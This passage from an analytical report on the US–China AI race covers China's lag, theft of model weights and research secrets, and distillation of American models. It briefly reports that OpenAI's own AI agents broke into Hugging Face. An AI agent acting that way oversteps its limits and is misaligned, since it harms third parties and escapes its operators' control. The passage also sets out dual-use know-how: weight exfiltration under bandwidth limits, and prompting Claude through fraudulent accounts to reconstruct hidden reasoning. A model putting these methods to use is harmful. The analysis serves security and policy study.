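Some Chinese executives have taken the opposite view. In January 2026, officials from Alibaba, Tencent and Zhipu warned that China had only a slim chance of catching up, and blamed American export controls on chips. An analyst in Semafor's *Chinese AI leaders warn the US' lead is widening* (2026) suggests that the warning was meant to lobby Beijing to let them buy Nvidia's chips. In late November, Ahmed wrote in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (2026) that a lag of up to nine months was possible, citing export controls and a crackdown on distillation. Epoch AI's average lag for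 open models has also risen, from three months between January 2023 and October 2025 to four in early 2026, though that was before K3.

Sources disagree partly because they measure the lag at different times. *China closes the technology gap with the US* (ABC News, 2026) reports that Moonshot's K3 was third in Artificial Analysis' ranking in July and ninth by mid-September, after new releases from Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and SpaceXAI. In late October, *중국 AI, 미국 턱밑 추격…문샷AI·딥시크 'AA 평가' 최상위권* (박, 2026), an article in a South Korean technology newspaper, reported that Moonshot's K3.1 Pro was fourth, 3 points behind the best American model. The lag shrinks when a Chinese company releases a model and grows again with each American release, so whether it appears to be shrinking or growing depends on the dates compared.

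The lead in months can also shrink while the capability gap grows. Thezvi made this point about K3, writing that China was fewer months behind than before, "but the months are denser now". The length of software task that AI can complete doubles about every four months, according to scaling01. At that rate, a rival six months behind can manage tasks about a third as long as the leader can. If the doubling time were eight months, a rival eight months behind could manage tasks half as long, so it would be further behind in months but closer in capability.

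There is fairly good evidence that the public lag was shrinking from the start of 2025 to the summer of 2026. The evidence since then is too thin to show a new trend. None of this evidence covers unreleased models.

### Checking a figure for the lag

Before relying on a figure, an assessor should find out which two models it compares, who chose the tests, and when each model came out. It is worth recalculating the lag for dates just before and just after the rival's latest release, and on private tests if there are any. The assessor should then add a range for how long the leader may have had a better unreleased model, and keep the result separate from any estimate of when the rival will reach the trigger capability. An estimate of the lag that would fall if the leader stopped releasing models is probably flawed.

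## Stealing model weights and research secrets

A thief could steal a leading company's model weights or its algorithmic secrets, which have different uses and require different protections.

### What a thief gains

A thief who steals the weights of the leader's current model can immediately run it or train it further for other purposes, while stolen research secrets help the thief build its own next model and the ones after that. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), a study from the American research organisation RAND, gives the example of reinforcement learning from human feedback, which uses people's judgements of a model's answers to improve the model. A rival that stole this method before its inventors published it could have improved every language model it trained from then on.

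A thief who lacks the compute, data and engineers to apply stolen secrets can do little with them except sell them to a country that has all three. Good methods can make up for some missing hardware. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues point to DeepSeek, whose V3 and R1 models competed with leading American ones after training on about a tenth of the compute. Even so, DeepSeek needed a lot of chips. The reported cost of $5.6 million covered only V3's final training run, and analysts put the company's total hardware spending at well over $500 million.

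As models get better at research, their weights become more valuable to steal than research secrets, because a stolen model can invent new methods itself. The thief's engineers can also work out some of the leader's existing methods by studying the weights. But stealing weights or secrets doesn't give the thief any chips. A reply to Abu Baker (2026), in *Mo Abu Baker's Shortform*, points out that in the fictional scenario *AI 2027*, China steals a leading American model and then makes slower progress because it lacks compute.

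### Getting a large file out

Companies can keep weights on a small number of guarded servers, where the size of the file helps to protect it. Suppose a model takes up one terabyte (1,000 gigabytes), and the company lets only 10 gigabytes a day leave the machines that hold it. Copying the model out through that connection would take

1,000 GB ÷ 10 GB per day = 100 days

If outgoing data were limited to 10 gigabytes a day, a thief would need 100 days to copy a one-terabyte model over the network. Security staff would have that long to notice, and an incomplete copy would be of little use to the thief. A model with 2.8 trillion parameters, like Kimi K3, takes up 2.8 terabytes at one byte per parameter, so copying it would take 280 days. But a thief who could compress the one-terabyte file to a quarter of its size without spoiling the model would need only 25 days. The limit also would not stop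 someone from carrying a disk out of the building.

A company that sells access to its model would find it hard to keep to a limit this tight. At roughly four bytes of text per token, OpenAI's estimated output of 10 trillion tokens a day comes to 40 terabytes, or 4,000 times the limit. A company could set a separate limit for each group of machines, but the limits would have to be loose enough to let the answers through, and a patient thief could send stolen data out within the same limits. A tight limit is much easier to impose on a model that the company keeps for its own research, because most of the output can stay inside the data centre.

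Research secrets are too small to be protected this way. Two thousand pages of plain text take up about six megabytes, less than a thousandth of one day's allowance. Participants in a workshop for RAND's study said that an idea as important as the transformer could leak through an overheard phone call or a conversation at a party. A company also can't lock its secrets in one place, because they exist in code, documents, messages and people's heads. The main defence is to divide the work so that few people know a whole method. Researchers tend to find this awkward because they often need to combine ideas from several projects.

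### Five levels of security

RAND's *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), by Nevo, Karpur and colleagues, proposes a scale of five security levels. Each level describes the attacker a company should be able to withstand. The later RAND study extends the scale to secrets.

| Level | Attacker | People and time | Budget for the operation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs | One person, several days | Up to $1,000 |
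| 2 | Professional hackers looking for easy targets | One person, several weeks | Up to $10,000 |
| 3 | Criminal groups, or a company's own staff | Ten people, several months | Up to $1 million |
| 4 | Leading state services, in ordinary operations | 100 people, a year | Up to $10 million |
| 5 | The most capable states, in top-priority operations | 1,000 people, several years | Up to $1 billion |

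The figures for people, time and budget are rough. An employee who steals from the inside, for example, has far less money than a criminal group but already has access that the group would have to gain. RAND is also less confident about the highest level. It says a level 4 system can "likely" stop most level 4 attacks, but only that someone could "plausibly" claim a level 5 system stops most level 5 attacks.

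A laboratory needs at least level 4 to protect itself against China. *Anarchy in the AI Arms Race* (Sarin, 2026) reports that RAND estimates the most capable states can each run more than 100 operations of that size a year, and that the FBI considers China's hacking programme bigger than those of all other major nations combined. If the Chinese government came to believe that ASI would decide its place in the world, it would presumably make the leading American laboratory one of its top targets, and level 4 would no longer be enough.

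AI companies don't publish their security levels. In *Security*, a talk about protecting data centres and weights, the security researcher Lisa Thiergart guessed that most leading laboratories were finishing level 2 and moving into level 3, and that a few might have started on parts of level 4. The talk is undated, so some laboratories may have improved since. If Thiergart is roughly right, these laboratories can keep out opportunists and perhaps criminal gangs, but not a capable state willing to spend a year trying.

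Level 5 security is still mostly a plan. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) set out a first version of the requirements in May 2026. Its web edition (2026) gives 2028 or 2029 as the target for reaching that level, and concentrates on buildings, hardware and staff because these take years to arrange. Even on schedule, Level 5 security could arrive after the automated AI researcher that OpenAI hopes to have by March 2028.

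Reaching level 5 would also change working life at a laboratory. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues list several measures for protecting secrets at that level: networks cut off from the outside world, a ban on remote work, travel restrictions, separate suppliers for separate projects, and living quarters on site. The experts they consulted mostly agreed that such measures were costly, but disagreed about whether the secrets justified them. Some experts with a background in ordinary computer security doubted the value of elaborate physical protection. Most of those from intelligence agencies thought it essential against a state, and they probably know more about how states steal secrets.

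### Known thefts and break-ins

The best-documented theft was by an employee, Linwei Ding, a software engineer at Google. Between May 2022 and April 2023, Ding took more than 2,000 pages of confidential files and uploaded them to a personal cloud account, according to Help Net Security's *Ex-Google engineer found guilty of stealing AI secrets*. In January 2026, a San Francisco jury convicted Ding on seven counts of economic espionage and seven of stealing trade secrets (Justice Department, *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*). *Justice Department Marks First Successful Prosecution of Chinese AI-Related Economic Espionage* (2026), from the American think tank FDD, calls this the department's first conviction for AI-related economic espionage.

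The files Ding stole concerned AI chips rather than a model, and Ding wanted them for a start-up in China, according to Bloomberg Government's *Ex-Google Worker Guilty of Stealing AI Tech for Chinese Firm* (2026). Chip designs could eventually help a rival get more compute, which weights and algorithmic secrets don't provide, but only if the rival also had factories able to make the chips. The verdict doesn't prove that Beijing ordered the theft, because American law counts stealing trade secrets as economic espionage if the thief intends or knows that it will benefit a foreign government, even if that government didn't ask for it. The case does show that one employee could keep removing files from one of the world's most technically capable companies for 11 months.

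OpenAI has had at least three break-ins. Fortune (2024) reported that an intruder got into the company's internal messaging system in early 2023 and obtained details of its technology. The intruder did not reach the systems where OpenAI builds its models. Executives told staff in April 2023 but did not tell the FBI or the public, according to CryptoSlate's *OpenAI did not reveal security breach in 2023*. The New York Times made the break-in public in July 2024. In spring 2026, attackers infected two employees' laptops and took login details for a service that distributes software. OpenAI said the attackers reached no customer data or production systems, according to *OpenAI caught in TanStack npm supply chain chaos* (2026).

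In the most serious case, the intruders were researchers at the security firm Hacktron who meant no harm. On July 25, 2026, they combined two flaws to take over several OpenAI employees' ChatGPT accounts, which gave them access to the company's internal code. To prove this without reading anything sensitive, they submitted a proposed change to OpenAI's main code base (rootxharsh, s1r1us and iamnoooob, 2026, *Hacking OpenAI*). They used Anthropic's Claude and said they needed less than 72 hours, according to CBS News' *AI security experts say they used Claude to hack ChatGPT*. OpenAI paid them a $6,500 reward (Waqas, 2026, *Cybersecurity Startup Uses Claude AI to Hack OpenAI, Earns $6,500 Bug Bounty*).

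A company's code contains many of its algorithmic secrets, so a real spy in Hacktron's position could have learned a great deal. Harjas concludes from the break-in that state hackers could easily steal the laboratories' secrets, which is reasonable for methods written down in code. But the break-in doesn't show that they could steal the weights. Hacktron did not claim to have reached the weights, and a company can keep them behind separate defences.

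The operation resembles a level 2 attack in size, with a few skilled people working for a few days. One success doesn't prove that OpenAI was below level 2, because a system at that level only has to stop most such attacks. But RAND described its attackers in 2024, when a small team couldn't get this much help from a model. Three people with Claude may now be able to do what once took ten. If so, a company has to keep improving its security just to stay at the same level.

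None of these cases involved the weights of a leading model. That may be because companies guard weights better than code, or because successful thefts have not become public. A state that stole a model would want to hide the theft, and the company might not notice it. For example, OpenAI took a week to discover that its own AI agents had broken into another company, Hugging Face, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026).

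The performance of Chinese models is some evidence against a large theft. If Chinese companies had the weights of the best American models, they could probably release something equally good straight away, but their models have been months behind. However, a government could have stolen a model and kept it from its own companies, and such a theft would not show up in public test results.

### Bribery, blackmail and pressure on families

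Spies can also get a laboratory's secrets from the people who work there. RAND consulted 20 experts in AI and security through a workshop in San Francisco in May 2025 and follow-up interviews. The experts consistently ranked human intelligence, which means gathering information through people, as the most important threat to algorithmic secrets.

This ranking is weaker evidence for blackmail than it first appears. Much of the experts' concern was about employees accidentally giving away information in casual conversation or at conferences. A foreign agent can encourage this by being good company and asking interesting questions, and the employee may never notice. The ranking is also based on informed opinions rather than a count of cases.

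Blackmailers threaten their targets with physical, legal or financial harm. They often create the threat themselves, by persuading someone to break a rule in a seemingly trivial way and then revealing that it was a serious offence. In extreme cases, according to Brass-Gershovich and colleagues, they threaten the target's family. An employer can do very little to protect relatives who live in the country making the threat.

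Intelligence services have used all these methods against other targets. RAND cites sailors who passed information to China for bribes, but its entry on extortion gives no example from an AI company. Ding was an insider with plans for a business, and prosecutors did not publicly allege blackmail in his case. It is reasonable to assume that a state would try bribery or blackmail for something as valuable as ASI, but there is too little evidence to estimate how often this happens now. Few victims would come forward, since an employee who has given in to a blackmailer has usually committed a crime.

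What the spy gets depends on what the employee can reach. Almost any researcher can describe a method from memory, but only some staff can touch the weights, and at level 4 a company requires two people to be present for the most sensitive work. Numbers matter too. If N people know a secret and each has a probability p of giving it away in a year, independently of the others, the chance that it gets out is

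1 − (1 − p)^N

If each person who knows a secret has an independent 0.1% chance of leaking it within a year, a figure chosen only for illustration, a secret known to 1,000 people has a 63% chance of leaking that year. If 50 people know it, the chance is about 5%. Dividing up the work so that fewer people know each secret therefore reduces the danger, even if the company can't tell which employees are under pressure. It also helps against a spy whom a foreign service has trained for years to get a job at the laboratory, because that spy sees only one part of the work.

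AI may raise or lower these numbers. If models do most of the research, fewer people need to know the methods, and no one can coerce a model by threatening its family. But an internal assistant with wide access to a company's code might reveal secrets to staff who shouldn't have them. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues also mention this danger. Hacktron's researchers needed only the employees' ChatGPT accounts to get to OpenAI's code.

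### Should laboratories pause until they are secure?

Paul Christiano thinks laboratories should pause further algorithmic progress until they can secure their weights and research secrets, according to Patel's summary in *Paul Christiano* (2026). Christiano heads the Alignment Research Center, a non-profit that works on keeping AI under human control, and helped invent reinforcement learning from human feedback. He recently joined OpenAI's board, but he was speaking for himself in his November 2026 interview.

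Christiano puts the chance of superintelligence within a year at about one in three on the present course. In a rapid intelligence explosion, he thinks developers would quite likely reach a point where they couldn't control the systems they were producing. A careful laboratory that saw this coming would want to slow down. But if China had stolen the model halfway through the explosion, slowing down would let China go ahead with the same system and the same faults. Each side would then have a reason to keep developing AI that neither could control. Good security takes a long time to build, so laboratories have to start on it before the explosion begins.

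The argument therefore holds as long as there is a second developer that won't stop, even if China is no more reckless than the United States and doesn't want to use ASI against anyone. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*, adds that weak security could prevent the leading developers from going slowly even if they agreed to.

An obvious objection is that a pause uses up the lead it is meant to protect. Suppose that the lead is L months, that a theft during the explosion would remove all of it, and that the probability of such a theft is q. Without a pause, the leader can expect to keep (1 − q)L months on average. If a pause of P months made theft impossible while the rival carried on at its normal pace, the leader would keep L − P. The pause preserves more of the lead only if

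P < qL

If the lead over China is eight months and the chance of theft is 50%, a pause to improve security has to be shorter than four months to be worthwhile. A pause of a few months to fix the worst weaknesses could meet that condition. Reaching security level 5, which would make the laboratories safe from a top-priority Chinese operation, would take until 2028 at the earliest. That is longer than any current estimate of China's lag, so a pause until then would use up the whole lead.

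The calculation is crude, and some of what it leaves out favours Christiano. A rival that copies the leader's methods has less to copy during a pause, so it would probably slow down too. Christiano also wants the leader to have time to spare when its systems become dangerous, which is not quite the same as having a longer expected lead. A laboratory might sensibly accept a shorter lead that it can rely on.

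The lag between models may also be the wrong measure of the American lead. *Can the US slow AI R&D and keep its lead over China?* (Parrack 2026), published two weeks before Christiano's interview, argues that the main American advantage is having about nine times as much AI compute, and that this is worth several years. Parrack's proposal is milder than Christiano's. The laboratories would slow their frontier research, for example by limiting the compute they use for it, but would continue to deploy AI. If Parrack is right about compute, the United States could pause for a fairly long time without losing its lead. A pause would also be less urgent, because a theft would do less damage than Christiano fears. China would have to run the stolen model on about a ninth of the chips, and the Americans might still have some room to slow down.

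A security pause would also have to include every company near the frontier, because a spy can turn to whichever competitor is still advancing and has the weakest security. In *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses*, Irving (2026) defends a pause by one laboratory on the condition that it resumes training if the others don't follow, with its staff working on alignment and products in the meantime. This limits what the laboratory loses but does little to prevent theft. Abu Baker thinks that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google could together manage a short slowdown, perhaps a month, without losing the lead to China.

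Irving also warns that companies find it hard to make conditional promises, since they would have to act on ambiguous evidence about what others are doing. Security is easier to judge, because governments could hire skilled attackers to try to break into each laboratory. The end of the pause could then depend on how many succeed. This test is much clearer than any existing test of whether a superintelligence will follow instructions. It could still miss the most serious threat, since no hired team has the staff and budget of a level 5 operation.

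AI's ability to strengthen defences is a better argument for using today's models on security now than for hurrying to build stronger ones, as some people might prefer. Models can find flaws for a company to repair, as Claude did for OpenAI with Hacktron's help. But they also help attackers, who need only one or two gaps, while a defender has to close nearly all of them. Models also can't quickly construct a shielded building or vet several thousand employees.

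Christiano argues persuasively that laboratories need security in place before their models reach the trigger capability, because they can't get a stolen model back. The case for stopping all algorithmic progress until they reach security level 5 is weaker, unless China pauses too or the American lead in compute is as valuable as Parrack thinks.

### Judging how likely a theft is

An assessor should estimate the risk of theft separately for weights and for algorithmic secrets at every laboratory near the frontier, because a rival needs to steal from only one. It helps to know which of RAND's attackers each laboratory can withstand, whether outsiders have tested this, how long the laboratory would take to notice a theft, and how many people know its most valuable methods. The estimates should also account for the rival's own chips, which determine how much use it could make of what it stole.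 A break-in to a company's code doesn't prove that its weights are easy to steal, and weights may be vulnerable even if no theft of them has been reported.

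## Learning from a rival's model through its answers

A rival that can't steal a model can still ask it questions and train its own model on the answers, which is called distillation. The rival needs only accounts on the leader's service. There is far more public evidence of distillation than of weight theft, although people disagree sharply about how much the copiers gain.

### How a student model learns from a teacher

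People in the field call the stronger model the teacher and the weaker one the student. The student's developer writes a large number of prompts about the skills it wants, sends them to the teacher and records the answers. It then trains the student to make those answers likely. For a prompt x and a recorded answer with tokens y₁, y₂ and so on, training adjusts the student's weights to reduce the loss

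L = −Σₜ log q(yₜ | x, y₁ … yₜ₋₁)

where q is the probability that the student gives to each token after the prompt and the answer so far. A token to which the student gave a probability of 1% adds 4.6 to the loss, and one to which it gave 50% adds only 0.7. Over many answers, the student comes to write much as the teacher would.

A developer who owns the teacher can also see the probability p that the teacher gave to every token v in its vocabulary, including the ones it didn't write. The loss is then

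L = −Σₜ Σᵥ p(v | x, y₁ … yₜ₋₁) log q(v | x, y₁ … yₜ₋₁)

Suppose the teacher gave "therefore" a probability of 60% and "however" 40%. A recorded answer contains only one of these words, while the probabilities cover both. Averaged over enough recorded answers, the two losses push the student in the same direction, so a rival that sees only text mostly needs more of it. Chinese developers have to work this way with American models, because the companies selling access don't reveal the necessary probabilities, according to Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?*

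Hidden reasoning is a bigger obstacle. A model does a limited amount of computation for each token, so it solves hard problems by working through many steps in writing before it answers. If the company shows customers only the answer, the student model has to learn to go straight from the problem to the answer without those steps. Lambert says in *How distillation is used today and what performance uplift it gives* that such data would be very hard to train on.

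Copiers therefore try to recover the model's reasoning. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) describes prompts from DeepSeek that asked Claude to imagine the reasoning behind a finished answer and write it out step by step. An explanation written afterwards may differ from the reasoning that produced the answer, but the student can still learn how to reason by training on it. DeepSeek also had Claude grade answers against a list of criteria. Such grades are useful for reinforcement learning, in which a model tries tasks and training favours the attempts that score well.

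### What the American companies allege

When DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025, OpenAI accused it of extracting hidden reasoning from OpenAI's models. In a disclosure quoted by Just Security, OpenAI said DeepSeek employees had written code to collect answers automatically and evaded OpenAI's access restrictions through disguised third-party routers. Google reported an attack that sent 100,000 queries to its Gemini model, according to Lawfare.

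Anthropic has given the most detailed numbers. In February 2026 it accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and the Shanghai company MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to conduct more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. In a letter to two senators dated June 10, it accused operators affiliated with Alibaba of using almost 25,000 accounts to conduct another 28.8 million exchanges between April 22 and June 5 (Euronext's *Anthropic says Alibaba illicitly extracted Claude AI model capabilities*). Lambert assumes 10,000 to 25,000 tokens per exchange, which gives the totals in the last column.

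| Company | Exchanges with Claude | Main skills sought | Tokens, on Lambert's assumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | over 150,000 | Reasoning, grading | 1.5–4 billion |
| Moonshot | over 3.4 million | Tool use, coding, vision | 34–85 billion |
| MiniMax | over 13 million | Coding, tool use | 130–325 billion |
| Alibaba | over 28.8 million | Software engineering, long tasks | 290–720 billion |

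Anthropic says it traced some DeepSeek accounts to particular researchers and matched data from Moonshot's requests to the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff. It also says it caught MiniMax's campaign before MiniMax released the model it was training, and that MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to a new Claude model within 24 hours of its release. Anthropic has a stake in the matter, and its counts depend on what it judged to be distillation, but its attributions are specific enough that the campaigns are unlikely to be imaginary.

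On September 8, the National Security Agency, the FBI and the cybersecurity agency CISA accused six Chinese companies of distilling American AI models, adding StepFun and Zhipu to the four that Anthropic had named. The agencies called distillation "the core—not merely a supplement" of the companies' strategy, according to CyberScoop's *Feds accuse China of ‘systematic’ distillation of U.S. AI models*, and said that Beijing was probably aware of it. SecureWorld's *U.S. Agencies Call Out China's Industrial-Scale Distillation of Frontier AI Models* (2026) notes that they presented no direct evidence that the state directed it.

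According to SecureWorld's summary, the agencies linked DeepSeek's R1 and V3 to a campaign whose targets included GPT-5. But GPT-5 came out seven months after R1, so it can only have contributed to later versions.

### The Chinese replies

China's commerce ministry called the accusations groundless the next day. It said that distillation was common practice, that some American companies had disclosed distilling Chinese models, and that China would take countermeasures if the US government acted against Chinese companies (Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. groundless allegations on Chinese AI firms* (2026)).

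The ministry is right that the practice is common. Asked in court whether his company xAI had distilled OpenAI's technology, Elon Musk answered "Partly", according to Interconnects' *The distillation panic*. Nvidia's Nemotron models learned in large part from Chinese open-weight models. But the ministry's point doesn't address the complaint about false accounts and extracting hidden reasoning. In testimony to the US Senate, Toner (2026) described the breach as contractual, since the companies' terms of service forbid customers to train competing models.

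In July, during a dispute over Moonshot's Kimi K3, the White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, accused the company of distilling Anthropic's Fable 5 on a large scale (Chow (2026), in *Trump tech official accuses China’s Moonshot AI of stealing from Anthropic*). Randy Xia, a Moonshot employee, replied that Fable came out on July 1 and K3 on July 15, implying that 15 days was too little time to train a frontier model (Wallstreetcn's *白宫高官指控Kimi“偷师”Anthropic，Kimi员工回怼*).

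Xia's dates leave out Fable's first release. It went on sale on June 9, and the US government restricted it three days later, according to eWeek's *Anthropic Accuses Alibaba of Extracting 28M Claude Responses*. It came back on July 1. Moonshot could have collected answers in both periods, but it still had very little time to collect, prepare and train on them. Lambert thinks Fable probably had no effect on K3, and the timing supports his view. The agencies repeated the Fable claim in September, but they also listed 17 other American models that Moonshot had allegedly distilled, and Xia's joke doesn't apply to those.

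### How much of China's progress comes from copying

DeepSeek published an experiment in which it trained smaller models from Alibaba's Qwen series on about 800,000 outputs from its own R1 model, roughly 4 billion tokens. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) gives the scores on AIME (a hard maths competition), MATH (easier competition problems) and GPQA (graduate-level science). Active parameters are those that a model uses for each token.

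| Model | Active parameters | AIME | MATH | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1 (teacher) | 37 billion | 79.8% | 97.3% | 71.5% |
| Student | 32 billion | 72.6% | 94.3% | 62.1% |
| Student | 14 billion | 69.7% | 93.9% | 59.1% |
| Student | 7 billion | 55.5% | 92.8% | 49.1% |
| Student | 1.5 billion | 28.9% | 83.9% | 33.8% |

The smallest student kept most of the teacher's score on MATH but little of it on AIME. On GPQA, a science test with four choices per question, it scored close to the 25% that guessing would give. Reaching the same scores without a teacher would take several times as much compute on GPQA and a hundred times or more on MATH, so the estimated saving from distillation depends heavily on the benchmark. DeepSeek also owned the teacher and could use its full reasoning, while a rival distilling Claude mostly can't use Claude's.

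Distillation brings smaller gains across a broad set of abilities. Olmo 3, an open model from the American institute Ai2, beat the best open models of its size after training on a sixth as many tokens, but distillation was only part of how it was trained. Epoch AI tentatively guesses that distillation shrinks a tenfold compute disadvantage severalfold without eliminating it.

That guess can be turned into months. If distillation cuts the compute needed for a given ability by a factor k, and effective compute grows tenfold a year, as Genewein and colleagues estimate, the saving is worth

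12 × log₁₀ k months

If distillation halves the compute a laboratory needs, the laboratory gains 3.6 months, and a fivefold reduction gains it 8.4 months. At the upper end, losing access to American models could double China's present lag. The lower end seems more likely, because most of a laboratory's compute goes on experiments, where distillation saves less than in a final training run.

Lambert's estimate is lower still. In *Open models recap*, a podcast with the AI engineer Florian Brand, he says Chinese laboratories can gain "a few months on a specific domain" by using American models' answers to get started where those models are far ahead. He considers DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges negligible. He thinks the much larger numbers for Moonshot and MiniMax could have meaningfully improved their models, but he doesn't think distillation was crucial to them.

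One reason for Lambert's doubts is that the best model is often not the best teacher. Researchers building open datasets of reasoning have repeatedly replaced an old teacher, the small Chinese model QwQ-32B, with stronger models and failed to get a better student. Nobody has explained why. Lambert isn't sure he could make Olmo smarter even if he had Claude's full reasoning.

Another, simpler argument in the podcast is that if distillation were enough, anyone could catch up with the best Chinese models by distilling them, and nobody has. The failure to catch up is weak evidence about K3, which had been out for only about a week, but better evidence about GLM-5.2, an earlier model from Zhipu.

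Both sides have a stake in this dispute. Anthropic wants protection from cheaper competitors, and says the Chinese advances depend "in significant part" on extracted capabilities. Lambert has built open models that rely on distillation and fears a crackdown would hurt them. Fedasiuk (2026), in *How to Stop China from Freeriding on American AI*, offers a helpful third opinion because he wants sanctions on the companies but still thinks distillation explains less of China's progress than Washington believes. He attributes R1's efficiency mainly to a change in reinforcement learning, and expects an end to distillation to "slow, not stop" that progress.

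The timing may also suggest that distillation had a modest effect. The Special Competitive Studies Project (SCSP), an American think tank, presents Anthropic's counts alongside the Epoch Capabilities Index in its October 2026 report, *China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models*. The American lead on that index fell from about 26 points in September 2023 to 3 in January 2025, then rose to 9 by November 2025. The agencies say that the campaigns have run since at least late 2024. If they began around then, most of the fall came before them, and the lead grew while they were running. But they may have begun earlier, and the point figures are read off a chart. SCSP warns that "Convergence does not establish causation" and credits Chinese engineers with real gains.

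Isolating the effect of the American data would require training the same model twice, once with the data and once without. Brand doubts anyone will publish such a comparison, because a Chinese laboratory would have to show how it got the data.

### Skills that copy well and skills that need practice

Distillation works well for passing on the form of competent work, such as how to lay out a solution, when to call a tool, and how to approach a coding task, and for starting a skill that the student model lacks. It works less well for broad factual knowledge, especially when the student is small.

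The ability to do long tasks is harder to copy. Suppose a student model makes a mistake it can't recover from on 1% of steps. It will finish about 37% of 100-step tasks (0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37), but almost no 1,000-step tasks. The teacher's transcripts won't help much with this, because they show how to continue from the situations a better model gets into. The student gets into worse ones, so it has to practise recovering from its own mistakes.

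Reinforcement learning provides that practice, but the student model has to generate the attempts itself, which takes most of the compute. Lambert recalls that a single final run at the American company Thinking Machines involved roughly 20 to 40 million attempts. He thinks paying Fable to grade that many would be far too expensive and slow, and might work no better than using one's own grader.

The published training recipes of Chinese models are consistent with this. According to Lambert's summary, Zhipu's GLM-5 first learned from examples, then went through three rounds of reinforcement learning, for reasoning, for acting as an agent and for general use. The examples could have come from Claude. The reinforcement learning needed Zhipu's own chips, and this kind of training accounts for a growing share of what the best models can do.

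### Could a student reach the trigger capability?

Copying a model could get a rival part of the way to superintelligence. AI research involves a lot of programming, running experiments and reading results, and Moonshot, MiniMax and Alibaba allegedly wanted Claude's coding and tool-use skills. A rival that copied those skills could then give its model research tasks that a computer can score, such as making a small training run more efficient.

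A rival may also end up with a better model than the one it copied. Anthropic's mid-sized Claude Sonnet was for a time better than the larger Opus, partly because Anthropic had distilled Opus into it well. But Anthropic had full access to Opus and plenty of compute.

The hardest skills to copy will probably be choosing which experiments to run and noticing when a promising result is wrong. The evidence for these judgments comes from experiments that take days and many chips, and the leader keeps its records of them in internal systems that customers never see. A rival would have to build up that experience itself. If the rival has a tenth of the leader's compute, distillation can get its model started on research but won't speed up the research much.

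A teacher model also can't pass on an ability it doesn't have. Denain told Lambert in September that the figures OpenAI and Anthropic had published were not strong evidence that AI was about to automate the whole job of an AI researcher. If the models now on sale are below the trigger capability, a rival that copied them perfectly would be below it too.

Distillation alone is therefore unlikely to get a rival past the trigger, but it could easily help the rival get there some months sooner. It supports the fixed-target argument less strongly than theft does.

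### Taking the best model off the market

The leader can limit what rivals learn by not selling its best model. Suppose an American company stops selling new models in January and reaches the trigger capability in July. A rival that copies the January model perfectly still has to make six months' worth of the leader's progress by itself, which will probably take it longer than six months.

In June 2026, the US government put export controls on Fable 5 and the stronger Mythos 5. Uren (2026) observes in *America Won't Beat the Distillation Ecosystem* that the controls probably stopped distillation, but only by blocking all other users too. The government lifted them on June 30, less than three weeks after imposing them. A model can clearly be kept off the market for a few weeks, but a year of lost revenue would be much harder to bear.

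A milder measure would be for the company to offer its best model only inside its own products, such as a chat application, and not let other companies' software connect to it directly. This would make it harder to collect the model's answers in bulk. Lambert expects no leading laboratory to risk this soon, because too many customers depend on direct access.

Withholding a model also fails if even one competitor keeps selling a similar one. The agencies say that Chinese companies have distilled Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok, so if Anthropic withdrew a model while xAI sold one nearly as good, Moonshot could distill that one instead and lose little. Every company near the trigger capability would have to withhold its models, and each would profit from selling while the others didn't.

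Laboratories use internal models to generate training data for the models they sell, so a product may carry some of the internal model's ability, and a rival can then copy the product. Some of the ability is lost at each step. Still, withholding the internal model from sale would not be enough for a company that wanted to protect its research skills. It would also have to keep those skills out of the products it sells.

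Kevin Xu, an investor whom Lambert quotes, argues that companies that depend on distillation never learn what they would need to take the lead, and that cutting them off might force them to learn it. That seems plausible over several years, but if the trigger capability is a year or two away, the months gained by a cut-off matter more.

### Accounts, resellers and bought conversations

Companies that keep selling access have to detect customers who are copying their models. Anthropic looks for large numbers of similar prompts, all aimed at one narrow skill and spread over coordinated accounts. But the traffic from each account can look ordinary. Alibaba's alleged campaign averaged about 26 exchanges per account per day, which a busy programmer could exceed. Banning accounts doesn't help for long. One network ran more than 20,000 at once and replaced those that Anthropic closed.

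The agencies also suggest giving suspected copiers worse answers, with shallower reasoning, without telling them, so that they don't switch to other accounts. This would spoil a real copier's training data, but it would also cheat any honest heavy user the company had mistaken for one. Customers who have heard of the practice may wonder whether it is happening to them.

Distillation is hardest to stop when it uses conversations that other people have already had with the model. Anthropic doesn't sell Claude in China, so Chinese users go through "transfer stations", resellers that pass requests on and disguise where they come from. Their prices can be 70% to 90% below the official ones, partly because some of them sell records of their customers' conversations to model developers. The customers are professors, students and programmers doing their own work, so their questions don't look like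 distillation.

Bought conversations are less useful than purpose-made ones because the developer can't choose the questions and the records leave out the model's hidden reasoning, which the customer never saw. Bought conversations are probably good for teaching a model everyday work but poor for teaching it advanced AI research, because few of a reseller's customers do that research.

Identity checks help only a little. Resellers forge identity papers, and when those fail, they travel to poor countries and pay real people to pass the checks in person. According to ASIS International, a House committee found that American companies tightened their controls after DeepSeek's success, but Chinese users kept their access through proxies, resellers and intermediaries abroad.

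Governments could punish the companies that benefit. Osmonbekov (2026) reported in Fortune that existing export controls don't cover unauthorised distillation, but in April a House committee unanimously approved a bill to identify and deter those responsible (CNAS, 2026). Alibaba would have something to lose because its shares are listed in New York. But Washington has been reluctant to act. In June it was ready to put more than 100 Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, on a trade blacklist, but held back to avoid a quarrel with Beijing. Uren expects the trade to adapt to anything short of an outright ban, and he is probably right about ordinary use of Claude.

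### Estimating what a rival can copy

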